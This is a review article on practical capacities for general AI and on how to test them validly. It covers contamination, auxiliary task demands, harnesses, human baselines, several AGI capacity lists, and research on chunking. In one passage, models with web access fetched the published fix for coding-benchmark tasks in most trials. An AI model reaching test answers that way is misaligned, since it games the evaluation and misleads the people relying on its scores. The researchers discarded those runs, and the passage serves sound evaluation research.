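# Practical Capacities a General AI System Would Need, and How to Test for Them

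## What a capacity is and how one is tested

General intelligence is competence across many kinds of task, including kinds the system has never encountered. A chess program that beats every human player is highly skilled but has almost no general intelligence, since it cannot plan a holiday or work out why a shelf fell down. People often describe what a general artificial intelligence (AI) system would need by listing capacities. Eight that often appear are chunking (storing several items as one unit); heuristics (rules of thumb that save effort); analogical reasoning (applying the pattern of a familiar situation to a new one); transfer learning (using what was learned on one task to do better on another); naive physics (everyday expectations about how objects, liquids and forces behave); counterfactual and modal reasoning (reasoning about what would have happened, and about what may, must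 or cannot be true); multi-aspect reasoning (considering several different factors together to reach an answer); and hierarchical planning (deciding the broad steps before the details). It is an open question whether a general system needs all eight, and whether they are separate abilities inside a machine. Answering either question requires a way to tell whether a given system has a given capacity.

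François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes skill from intelligence, which it defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks lie from that experience. By this definition, two players who reach the same level at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million, differ greatly in intelligence. Efficiency may not be all that people want from a general system, since a slow learner that ended up able to do everything would still be very useful. Either way, test designers should be wary of high scores, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce one on almost any fixed task without helping the system on the next.

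### Capacity, task and mechanism

A capacity is something a system can reliably do across many tasks. A task is a particular piece of work with a standard of success, and a mechanism is the internal process the system uses to exercise the capacity. For example, adding any whole numbers is a capacity, and totalling the four prices on a shop receipt is a task. Because a capacity is defined by its function, two systems can have the same one through different mechanisms. A child may add from right to left and carry the tens, while a cash register adds in binary.

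The vision scientist David Marr turned this distinction between what a system computes and how it does so into a general method. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies his three levels to AI. The computational level concerns which problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level concerns the physical machinery. A system can resemble a person at one level but not the others. The paper also distinguishes human-level performance, which means getting as many answers right as people do, from human-like performance, which includes making similar errors and being unsure about the same things. A list of practical capacities requires only human-level performance.

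How a system produces its answers is still evidence of whether it has a capacity. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, contrast a model that holds a giant table of memorised sums with a model that has learned a general procedure for adding. Both give the same answers to sums in the table. The table fails on any sum outside it, so a system that relies on it lacks the capacity, whereas the general procedure counts as competence even if no human adds that way. A real network can contain both. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments on small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A general algorithm had already formed in these networks while memorised answers were still causing errors on new sums. Scores on new sums improved only later in training, when the memorised answers disappeared.

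The capacities are practical because they serve an agent that must act with limited time, memory and information. A reasoner without those limits would not need several of them. It could compare every option instead of using a rule of thumb, and follow every sequence of actions to its end instead of making a coarse plan. Real agents have deadlines. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, gives the example of one system that books a flight in one minute and another that needs six hours. A test result should therefore include the time and other resources the system used, as well as whether its answer was right.

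### Why a score is not yet a capacity

A capacity can't be observed directly, so testers have to infer it from a score, and the inference can go wrong in both directions. Linguists and psychologists draw this distinction using Noam Chomsky's terms competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence as its ability to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a well-prepared student who panics performs badly despite having it. A practical capacity requires a little more than competence in this sense, because a system that can do something only under ideal conditions does not do it reliably.

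A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the capacity it is named for. Psychologists developed the idea for traits, such as personality, that no one can check directly. It applies equally to benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that developers use to compare AI systems. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text and usually receive further training to reason and use tools. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting these benchmarks offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed. Most articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

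An invented example shows how the inference fails. To test whether a language model can judge balance, a researcher writes this question: "Two identical blocks, each 10 centimetres long, lie one on top of the other, and the upper block sticks out 6 centimetres past the end of the lower one. Does it stay there when you let go?" The upper block tips over, because more than half of it has nothing underneath.

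The model could answer correctly with no grasp of balance. Its training data may have included the question, or a near copy from a school worksheet. The presence of test items or their solutions in training data is called contamination. Or the model may have learned a shortcut, such as "anything over 5 centimetres falls". That rule gives the right answer for 10-centimetre blocks but not for 20-centimetre ones, so the model would still get a perfect score if the researcher used only 10-centimetre blocks.

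Now let the model fail. The researcher draws the same two blocks as rows of dashes, one dash to the centimetre, and the model replies that the upper block stays put. Perhaps it cannot judge balance. Perhaps it miscounted the dashes, took the overhang for 4 centimetres and reasoned correctly from there. Counting is in that case an auxiliary demand, something a test requires besides the capacity under study. (A long dispute over analogy puzzles made of letter strings turns on the same suspicion about counting.)

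The idea of auxiliary task demands comes from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a test of reasoning because the instructions were too long to remember. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish these demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas putting the same sum in a story adds reading without making the arithmetic harder. They tested 13 openly available models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), by more and less demanding methods. For grammar, the more demanding method was to ask the model which of two sentences was better, and the less demanding one was to compare the probabilities the model gave the two sentences. The less demanding methods generally produced better scores, and the gap tended to be widest in the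 smallest models. However, one of the five model families showed no clear trend with size, and in one of the four domains the effect of size was not statistically significant.

Those models are small and old by present standards, and the trend suggests that misreading a plain question explains fewer failures in today's systems. Limits on computation can still cause failures. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model from 2025 that can run its internal processing for more or fewer rounds before it answers. The model had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". A score for a practical capacity is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with how much computation the system was allowed.

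Auxiliary demands can be used to excuse any failure unless someone removes the demand and tests again. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes one case where this revealed a capacity and one where the failure persisted. Infants drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when psychologists measured where infants looked, which requires no skill with the hands, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests they expected the objects to fall. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, and the shape of their vocal tract might be to blame. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing does not depend on the vocal tract, his failure is much better evidence of a missing capacity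 than chimpanzees' failure to speak.

### What a good test includes

The most direct remedy is a control condition, a matched version of the test that removes only the feature of interest. For the blocks drawn in dashes, the researcher can keep the drawing and ask how many centimetres the upper block sticks out, which still requires reading the drawing and counting but not judging balance. If the model fails this control, its answer to the original question isn't evidence either way about its ability to judge balance. If it passes but still says that the block stays, miscounting is no longer a good explanation for the error. To detect shortcuts, the researcher can also delete the blocks' lengths, which makes the question unanswerable, and check whether the model's replies still match the answer key. Bean and colleagues recommend the same approach for benchmarks in general, with separate scores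 for subtasks such as following a strict answer format, which 21.1% of the benchmarks in their review required.

A system cannot have memorised held-out items, which the researcher keeps private until the test. They matter because contamination happens even when developers act in good faith. For example, Bean and colleagues report that scores on GSM8K, one of the best-known benchmarks, made up of school mathematics problems, dropped significantly when researchers wrote new questions of the same kind. But keeping items private does not prevent shortcuts. The 5-centimetre rule will still work on a hundred new block questions if all the blocks are 10 centimetres long.

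To check whether a score depends on surface details, the researcher has to change them. Surface details are those that should make no difference to someone who has the capacity, such as the wording, the order of the sentences, the range of the numbers, or whether the problem involves blocks or books on a shelf. A stable score across such changes rules out dependence only on the details that changed. The range of the numbers is easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues point out that examiners who forbid calculators choose numbers that are convenient to work with, so a benchmark built from such an exam cannot predict how a model will do with awkward ones. The researcher also has to judge which details are surface ones. Changing the colour of the blocks leaves the problem the same, for example, but making them magnetic does not.

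A human baseline is the set of scores that a described sample of people achieved on the same items, and under the same conditions, as the AI system. It guards against faulty answer keys and unfair comparisons. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people a sample of items from nine well-known benchmarks and found that their judgements matched the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. On one benchmark, about whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had deliberately picked subjective subjects such as humour and morality, so the figure is weak evidence about block-stacking, where physics settles the answer. But it shows that where human judgement is the standard, the answer key needs checking against people's answers.

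Human baselines most often fall short because people and models are tested under different conditions. In one experiment on deeply nested sentences, people outperformed language models, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. Millière and Rathkopf recount that when Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples, the models did as well as the people or better. Some differences are unavoidable. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley and colleagues observe that people tire while an algorithm can repeat a task indefinitely, and that a person cannot set aside everything else they know about the scene in front of them. Time limits are easy to report, but few studies do so. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text, and found that 49 gave a human baseline but only one of those stated how long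 the people had.

Running a test several times helps rule out luck. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which the scores from ten identical runs of one system, on a benchmark of real software repairs, differed by up to 6 percentage points. When two systems are run only once each, a lead of 2 or 3 points is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Yet only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

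The last thing to report is the harness, the software that feeds a model the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. When a model works through a long task with tools, the score depends on both the model and the harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that among leading models on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark in one harness and 55.4% in another, while six leading models in the same harness scored within 4.9 points of each other.

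Liu and Han are more sceptical, because almost all such comparisons rest on single runs. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses and also reran the same combinations unchanged. On the hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same harness. No harness was best overall, but particular pairings showed large effects in opposite directions. OpenCode trailed both rival harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 with another. Its deficit was associated with replies that hit a length limit and that OpenCode did not continue. This auxiliary demand came from the software and was unrelated to programming. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, also found that the same harness raised some models' scores and lowered others'. The claim that harnesses generally matter more than models looks too strong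 on this evidence, but there is still good reason to name the harness, since no one can correct for an effect whose direction depends on the pairing.

The description of a capacity should include what the model had access to. In Liu and Han's early runs, the models had web access, and in 71% of the trials with two of the model families, they fetched the published fix from the site where programmers had posted it. Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed web access.

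## The lists that have been proposed

The eight capacities introduced earlier recur in the literature of psychology, logic and AI, but no single published source seems to contain exactly those eight. Five published lists overlap with them to different degrees. The lists differ largely because their authors started from different evidence: the judgement of a workshop, studies of infants, decades of programming, statistics on human test scores, and a survey of research on the mind.

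### Judgement, child development and engineering

In 2009, researchers met at the University of Tennessee to outline a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the broad range of abilities found in people. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) presents the outcome, which includes 14 areas of competence. Among them are memory, reasoning, planning and communication, as well as emotion and motivation, neither of which is a heading in any of the other four lists. Reasoning includes physical and causal reasoning as well as deduction and induction, and planning has separate entries for tactics and strategy.

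Adams and colleagues called their list intuitive, not rigorous, because cognitive science could not yet supply a complete one. They cared more about breadth than about the particular entries, since a designer who starts with a test environment may choose only the tasks that suit it. One test they proposed was for a system to learn many video games, including some its developers had never seen, using only the picture, sound, score and controls.

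In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) started from experiments on infants and children. They argue that an ability that appears early in life is more likely to be a foundation for later learning, because a person has it before learning later skills. Their list begins with two such abilities, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. Intuitive physics, also called naive physics, includes the expectation that objects are solid and continue to exist, which infants have by about two months. Intuitive psychology is the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. Further ingredients concern learning: building causal models of how things work, composing new ideas out of familiar parts, and "learning-to-learn", in which experience of earlier tasks speeds up later ones. The rest concern speed, and include using approximate calculation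 and learned responses in place of slow, deliberate planning.

Their main illustration is the video game Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. After about 924 hours of practice, a neural network from 2015 scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after about two hours. Two members of the team watched two minutes of expert play and reached the professional's level within 20 minutes. A person can also take on a new goal immediately, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the network would have needed retraining.

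A reviewer objected that the Frostbite comparison was unfair because the network started from nothing, while the people had years of experience. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and machines that learn like people shouldn't either. Language models now come to a new task with broad prior training, so the comparison no longer describes the leading systems. The evidence about infants is not outdated in the same way, but it concerns how people learn, and Lake and colleagues say their article has little bearing on AI that is not inspired by human cognition.

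*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) instead lists 16 requirements for a general system that people could trust where mistakes have serious consequences. The list was shaped by Lenat's four decades of building Cyc, a program that reasons from tens of millions of hand-written logical statements about everyday life. One requirement is analogy. Another, "modal-fluency", covers statements about what is possible or necessary and about what someone hopes, fears, believes or plans. It is therefore wider than modal reasoning as this report uses the term, since "Jane believes that the shop is open" describes Jane's mind and not whether the shop could be shut. A third requirement is weighing arguments for and against an answer when a question has no objectively correct one, such as which college to attend.

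The list leans towards what a formal logic can express. For example, it has a separate entry for quantifiers, which mark the difference between "every Swede has a king" (they all have the same king) and "every Swede has a mother" (they don't all have the same mother). The builders of a logical language have to get this right, but a psychologist drawing up a list might leave it out. Planning and learning have no separate entries, because Lenat and Marcus regard both as combinations of the 16 on the list.

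### Ten abilities from human test scores

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. To make this measurable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human test scores. They call the theory the best-supported model of human intelligence, but also cite published criticisms of it.

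Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from factor analysis, a way of explaining why scores on different tests are correlated. Suppose people who do well on a test of number series also tend to do well on a test of shape puzzles. Psychologists may explain this by a factor, an underlying ability that both tests draw on. In the simplest case, each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between the two tests should equal the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 predict a correlation of 0.56. With many tests, the analyst looks for a small set of factors that comes close to reproducing all the correlations. The theory arranges these factors in layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and many narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning, below those.

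This method can find only abilities in which people differ. If every adult knows that a dropped bottle breaks, a test of that knowledge gives everyone the same score, and there is no correlation to analyse. A list based on such data is therefore likely to understate what nearly all adults can do, and a machine may well fail at those things. Hendrycks and colleagues did add some questions of this kind, including one about a glass bottle falling on concrete.

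"A Definition of AGI" lists ten abilities, each worth ten points out of 100. It scores two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
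| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (AGI score)** | **27%** | **57%** |

Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, ten came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all, and 17 came from reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that language models struggled with most of their 16 requirements. Two years later GPT-5 received full marks for deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know and want), but still scored zero for adaptation (discovering an unstated rule from feedback on one's guesses). GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which the framework tests with tasks such as recalling the previous day's conversation.

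The score depends on the grader more than its precision suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so that people can always use the best tests available. Anyone can grade a system by hand, and two graders may reach different totals. A score of 100% requires mastery of every tested area, which many people with a degree do not have. In AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, the framework's creators describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. That is a fair description of its score, but the remaining points may take much more or much less work than those already earned. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the cognitive profile, which is the separate score for each ability, along with the total.

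The 57% score is for a model from 2025. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although newer models had overtaken both. The commentator Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guesses that the later GPT-5.4 would score higher with suitable software around it, especially on memory, but would not reach 100% on every ability. He also suspects that a perfect score would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to benchmark.

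### The DeepMind faculties and protocol

The Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to list ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, and executive functions include planning and suppressing habitual responses. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these building blocks.

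This division gives more room to self-control and less to school subjects than the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues do. Mathematics, which makes up a tenth of the AGI score, appears here as one entry under reasoning and one under problem solving. Speed is not a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

Their protocol for measuring a system has three stages. First, the tester gives the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private and should vary in format and in difficulty for people, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should reflect the population, except that everyone in it has completed at least upper secondary school. Finally, the tester calculates the percentage of these people the system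 outperforms on each faculty. If it beats 640 out of 1,000 people at planning and other executive tasks, it is at the 64th percentile for executive functions.

The result is a cognitive profile with no overall score. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, which Burnell and colleagues expect to show up in at least some real work. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost everyone. Burnell and colleagues chose the 99th percentile over the best human score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. But a percentile doesn't show how far ahead a system is, so one that narrowly beats everyone gets the same score as one that beats them by a wide margin.

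Tools complicate the comparison between AI systems and people. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and may be unable to separate them. But a system that looks up historical events online is demonstrating search rather than memory. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test still does not measure memory.

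Burnell and colleagues argue that several frameworks, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their own protocol would supply those comparisons, but the profiles they published are of hypothetical systems. They also found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and were working with academic researchers to build private tests.

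### Where the eight capacities appear

In the table below, "yes" means the capacity has its own entry, under that name or a close synonym. "Partly" means a broader or related entry covers some of it. Readers could reasonably disagree with a few of the "partly" judgements.

| Capacity | Adams and colleagues | Lake and colleagues | Lenat and Marcus | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
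|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | No | Partly: composing ideas from parts | No | No | No |
| Heuristics | No | Partly: fast approximate inference | Partly: rules for preferring one argument | No | No |
| Analogical reasoning | No | No | Yes | Partly: induction | Yes |
| Transfer learning | No | Yes: learning-to-learn | Partly: learning, as a combination | No | Partly: concept formation |
| Naive physics | Yes: physical reasoning | Yes | Partly: broad knowledge | Partly: common sense; spotting implausible videos | Yes |
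| Counterfactual and modal reasoning | Partly: causal reasoning | Partly: causal models | Yes, for modal reasoning | No | Partly: causal problem solving |
| Multi-aspect reasoning | No | No | Partly: arguments for and against | No | Partly: resolving conflicting information |
| Hierarchical planning | Partly: planning; creating subgoals | Partly: planning with learned models | Partly: planning, as a combination | Partly: planning | Partly: planning; breaking problems into subgoals |

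Only naive physics and planning appear in some form in all five lists. No list has a separate entry for chunking, heuristics, or planning at several levels.

The DeepMind taxonomy omits chunking because it deliberately lists functions, not mechanisms. For memory, Burnell and colleagues want to know how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately. Someone who stores the digits 194519691989 as three famous years will get a better memory score than someone who stores them as twelve separate digits, but a tester can't tell why from the score. A separate test for chunking therefore has to compare how well a system remembers material that can be grouped and material that can't.

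Heuristics are missing for a similar reason. Burnell and colleagues class a system's typical problem-solving strategies as propensities, things it tends to do, and leave them out of the taxonomy. Cyc shows how much such strategies can matter even when a list of requirements omits them. Lenat and Marcus require sufficient speed, but Cyc's general method for proving statements was so slow that it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched that method off. Cyc now relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast on a narrow kind of problem.

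Transfer is hard to measure with a battery of tests that a system takes only once, because the tester has to compare performance with and without the earlier experience. A high score on a new task could come from transfer, but the system might have done just as well without any relevant experience.

The missing entry for modal reasoning looks more like an oversight. Burnell and colleagues' description of deduction mentions the logical concepts "and", "or", "all" and negation, but not "possibly" or "necessarily". A system could master everything in that description and still confuse what did not happen with what could not have happened.

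The test for an entry may not measure the capacity the entry names. For planning, which is worth one point out of 100, Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a 14-day trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik with fixed stays, limited direct flights and a meeting in Bucharest near the end. Three cities can be visited in only six orders, and only one of them works here, so a system can try all six without ever making a coarse plan and filling in the details. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that solving their examples does not prove that a system has solved the task in general. GPT-5's full mark for planning is therefore weak evidence that it can plan longer projects.

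The lists draw on much of the same research into human thinking, so the entries in the table are also not independent evidence that a machine needs a given capacity. One may recur only because psychologists have studied it for a long time. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will be irrelevant to artificial systems, and that those systems will have cognitive processes that people lack.

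## Chunking, or storing several items as one unit

Someone who has to remember the letters FBICIA can store the names of two American agencies, FBI and CIA, instead of six separate letters. Each name is a chunk. Memory is limited, and chunking lets a system that notices recurring patterns fit more into the same space.

Researchers use "chunking" for several processes. Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane (2016), in *What's in a Name?*, separate deliberate from automatic chunking. Deliberate chunking is a conscious strategy, such as grouping neighbouring items, sorting a mixed list into fruit and vehicles, recoding the items into another notation, or tying them to something already known. The last two can be combined. For example, the binary number 0000011110010011 is 1939 in decimal, and 1939 is the year the Second World War began. Automatic chunking is unconscious and comes with experience, as when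 a child learns a first language or a chess player gets used to common arrangements of pieces. It leaves lasting units in long-term memory, whereas someone who uses a deliberate strategy to hold a phone number for a few seconds may keep no trace of it. People can usually explain their deliberate chunks, but experimenters have to infer the automatic ones from clues such as pauses and eye movements.

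### Miller's recoding

Miller (1956) found that short-term memory is limited far more by the number of items than by the information in each. He called these items chunks. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so a person who can repeat seven of them is holding about 23 bits. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits. If 23 bits were the limit, people would remember two or three such words, or 23 binary digits. They remembered about five words and about nine binary digits.

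People can therefore remember more if they put more information into each chunk. For example, the 18 binary digits 101000100111001110 are too many for almost anyone to repeat after one hearing. But a listener can split them into groups of three and rename each group as a digit from 0 to 7. A 1 counts as 4 in the first position, 2 in the second and 1 in the third, so the group 101 becomes 4 + 0 + 1, or 5.

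| Binary group | 101 | 000 | 100 | 111 | 001 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octal digit | 5 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

The six octal digits 504716 are easy to remember, and they lose no information because each stands for exactly one group of three binary digits.

Miller describes how Sidney Smith tested chunking on 20 people, who could at first repeat nine binary digits or seven octal ones. After five or ten minutes with a recoding scheme, they all remembered more binary digits, though fewer than their octal span implied. Smith then drilled himself for much longer. He could remember 12 octal digits, and by recoding every three binary digits as one octal digit, he could remember 36 binary digits, three times as many. Groups of four and five should have given him 48 and 60, but he got about 40 with each. Miller explains that the 20 people gained less than expected because translation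 has to be almost automatic, or people lose the next few digits while they are still translating the last.

### Chess positions, real and scrambled

Researchers can use chess to study chunks that people have built up over years. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed positions to a master, a strong club player and a beginner for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild what they had seen. From real games with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. As a control, Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces at random, which removed the familiar arrangements but kept the same pieces and viewing time. All three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage. The master's advantage on real positions therefore could not have come from a better memory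 in general.

That result came from only three people, and later experiments changed part of it. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments with random boards. The strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's own study, where the master placed about two pieces and the beginner three. The skill advantage on random boards is small, though. Players rated 400 points higher, roughly the gap between a good club player and a master, recalled about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one. Gobet and Simon's explanation is that a few familiar patterns appear by chance even on random boards, and a master knows more patterns to recognise.

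The same thing happens outside chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined 28 samples from fields including music and computer programming. Expertise correlated at 0.41 with memory for scrambled material, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results. Scrambling therefore weakens the effect of chunks but does not eliminate it.

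Experts recall larger chunks, but it is less clear whether they also recall more of them. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. They counted pieces as a chunk if a person placed them consecutively on two successive attempts. On real positions, the players' largest chunks averaged 4.56 pieces, compared with 2.60 for the non-players. The players also recalled more chunks, with an average of 2.74 compared with 1.02. A leading computer model of chess memory predicts almost no difference in the number of chunks. The counting method may explain some of the gap between the groups, since a non-player who remembers a piece on only one of the two attempts gets no credit for it.

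### Whether a chunk frees memory for other items

People remember familiar groups better, but not necessarily because the groups take up less memory. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Norris, Kalm and Hall, 2019) tested two explanations. One is compression, in which a short code replaces the group, as one octal digit replaces three binary digits. The other is reconstruction, which psychologists call redintegration, in which short-term memory holds every word separately and long-term knowledge helps fill in what is missing as the traces fade.

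Reconstructing a word from a faded trace works like a guess that follows Bayes' theorem, in which a word's probability is proportional to how well it fits the trace multiplied by how common it is. Suppose the original word was "lisp", and the trace fits "lisp" twice as well as "list", but "list" is ten times as common. The odds are then five to one in favour of "list", and the person remembers the wrong word. People do make errors of this kind. With a familiar phrase, the same bias usually helps, because someone who remembers "oil" and a faint word beginning with "c" will probably arrive at "can".

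The two explanations differ in what they imply for the rest of the list. Suppose a list of seven words contains the familiar pair "oil can" and five unrelated words. If the pair is compressed into one unit, it frees a place, and memory for the other five words should improve. If the pair is only easier to reconstruct, memory for the other five should stay the same.

In the first experiment, 28 people read lists of seven words containing up to three pairs, repeating "the" aloud to prevent rehearsal. They then chose which of two words had been in the list. They were right about 80% of the time for words in pairs and 73% for single words, however many pairs the list contained. More practice with the pairs did not change this pattern. When people instead recited the list in order, recall of single words improved as pairs were added. Nearly all the improvement was at the fifth position in lists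 with three pairs, where knowing the positions of the pairs left few places for the single word. Together, these results favour the reconstruction explanation.

Three further experiments used groups of three words, and this time the single words did benefit. In the last one, people put 55% of words in the right position when the list had no triples, 76% with one and 94% with two, and the single words contributed to the rise. In the experiments that tested recall in order, mainly the words after a triple benefited. This makes sense if people store words as they arrive and do not go back to improve the earlier ones. It does not fit a simple model of memory as a set of boxes, in which a freed box should help any word.

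Norris and colleagues think pairs and triples differ because recoding takes time or effort, and recoding a pair may save too little memory to make up for it. They did not measure this demand directly, but other experiments they describe show that it exists. In one, people who had spent nine days learning to read binary digits in octal did worse than two groups who had learned other methods when all three groups saw nine digits for half a second. In another, people practised recoding for 28 sessions, and their advantage fell from about 50% to 12% when the digits came four times as fast. Chunk size cannot be the whole explanation, because an earlier study of coloured rings found that familiar pairs of colours did free memory for unfamiliar ones. However, those rings all appeared at once, whereas words in a list have to be taken in one after another.

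### Chunking in Soar

In the computer program Soar, a chunk is a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". Soar is a cognitive architecture, a general design for a mind that researchers can give different knowledge and tasks. In ACT-R, a rival architecture, a chunk is a fact such as 2 + 2 = 4, and Gobet and colleagues warn against confusing the word's meanings.

Soar makes a new rule after getting stuck and working out what to do. The Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a square frame with one gap, provides an example:

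1. Soar compares its rules with the board. Two moves are possible and no rule prefers either, which is called an impasse.
2. Soar creates a substate, a temporary workspace that, as *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains, contains the reason for the impasse and a link to the original situation.
3. In this workspace Soar tries both moves on an imagined board and finds that sliding tile 3 to the left puts it where it belongs.
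4. Soar returns the result, a preference for moving tile 3, and deletes the workspace.
5. Soar works out which features of the original board led to the result and writes a rule: if the gap is just left of tile 3 and tile 3 belongs there, prefer that move.

The next time those conditions hold, the rule gives the answer at once and, as *Flexibly Instructable Agents* describes, the impasse does not occur. Because the rule leaves out the tiles that played no part in the reasoning, it also applies to boards Soar has never encountered. *Towards Chunking as a General Learning Mechanism* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1984) found that Soar improved with practice and transferred what it had learned, in this puzzle, in noughts and crosses and in part of a computer-configuration task. But any error in the reasoning carries over into the rule. If moving tile 3 home traps another tile and Soar did not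 look that far ahead, it will repeat the mistake, and more quickly, whenever the rule applies.

Soar's chunks save time, whereas Miller's save space. Soar's working memory has no limit on the number of elements, so it has no need to pack them together. The new rules do have a cost, because the program must keep checking whether their conditions hold. In the late 1980s the computer scientist Steven Minton named this the utility problem. He calculated the value of a rule as follows:

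utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking it

Suppose a rule applies once in every 100 decisions and saves 200 milliseconds each time, an average of 2 milliseconds per decision. If checking the rule takes 3 milliseconds, it slows the program by an average of 1 millisecond per decision. A thousand such rules would slow each decision by a second, even if every rule were correct. To avoid this, Minton estimated the value of each rule and discarded those that took more time than they saved.

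### Tokenisation, summaries and plain storage

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokenisation resembles chunking because it turns several characters into one unit, and developers often build the list of tokens by repeatedly merging pairs that occur together. But they fix that list before they train the model. A new six-letter code does not get its own token even if it appears a hundred times in one document, so a model that treats the code as a unit must do so in some other way.

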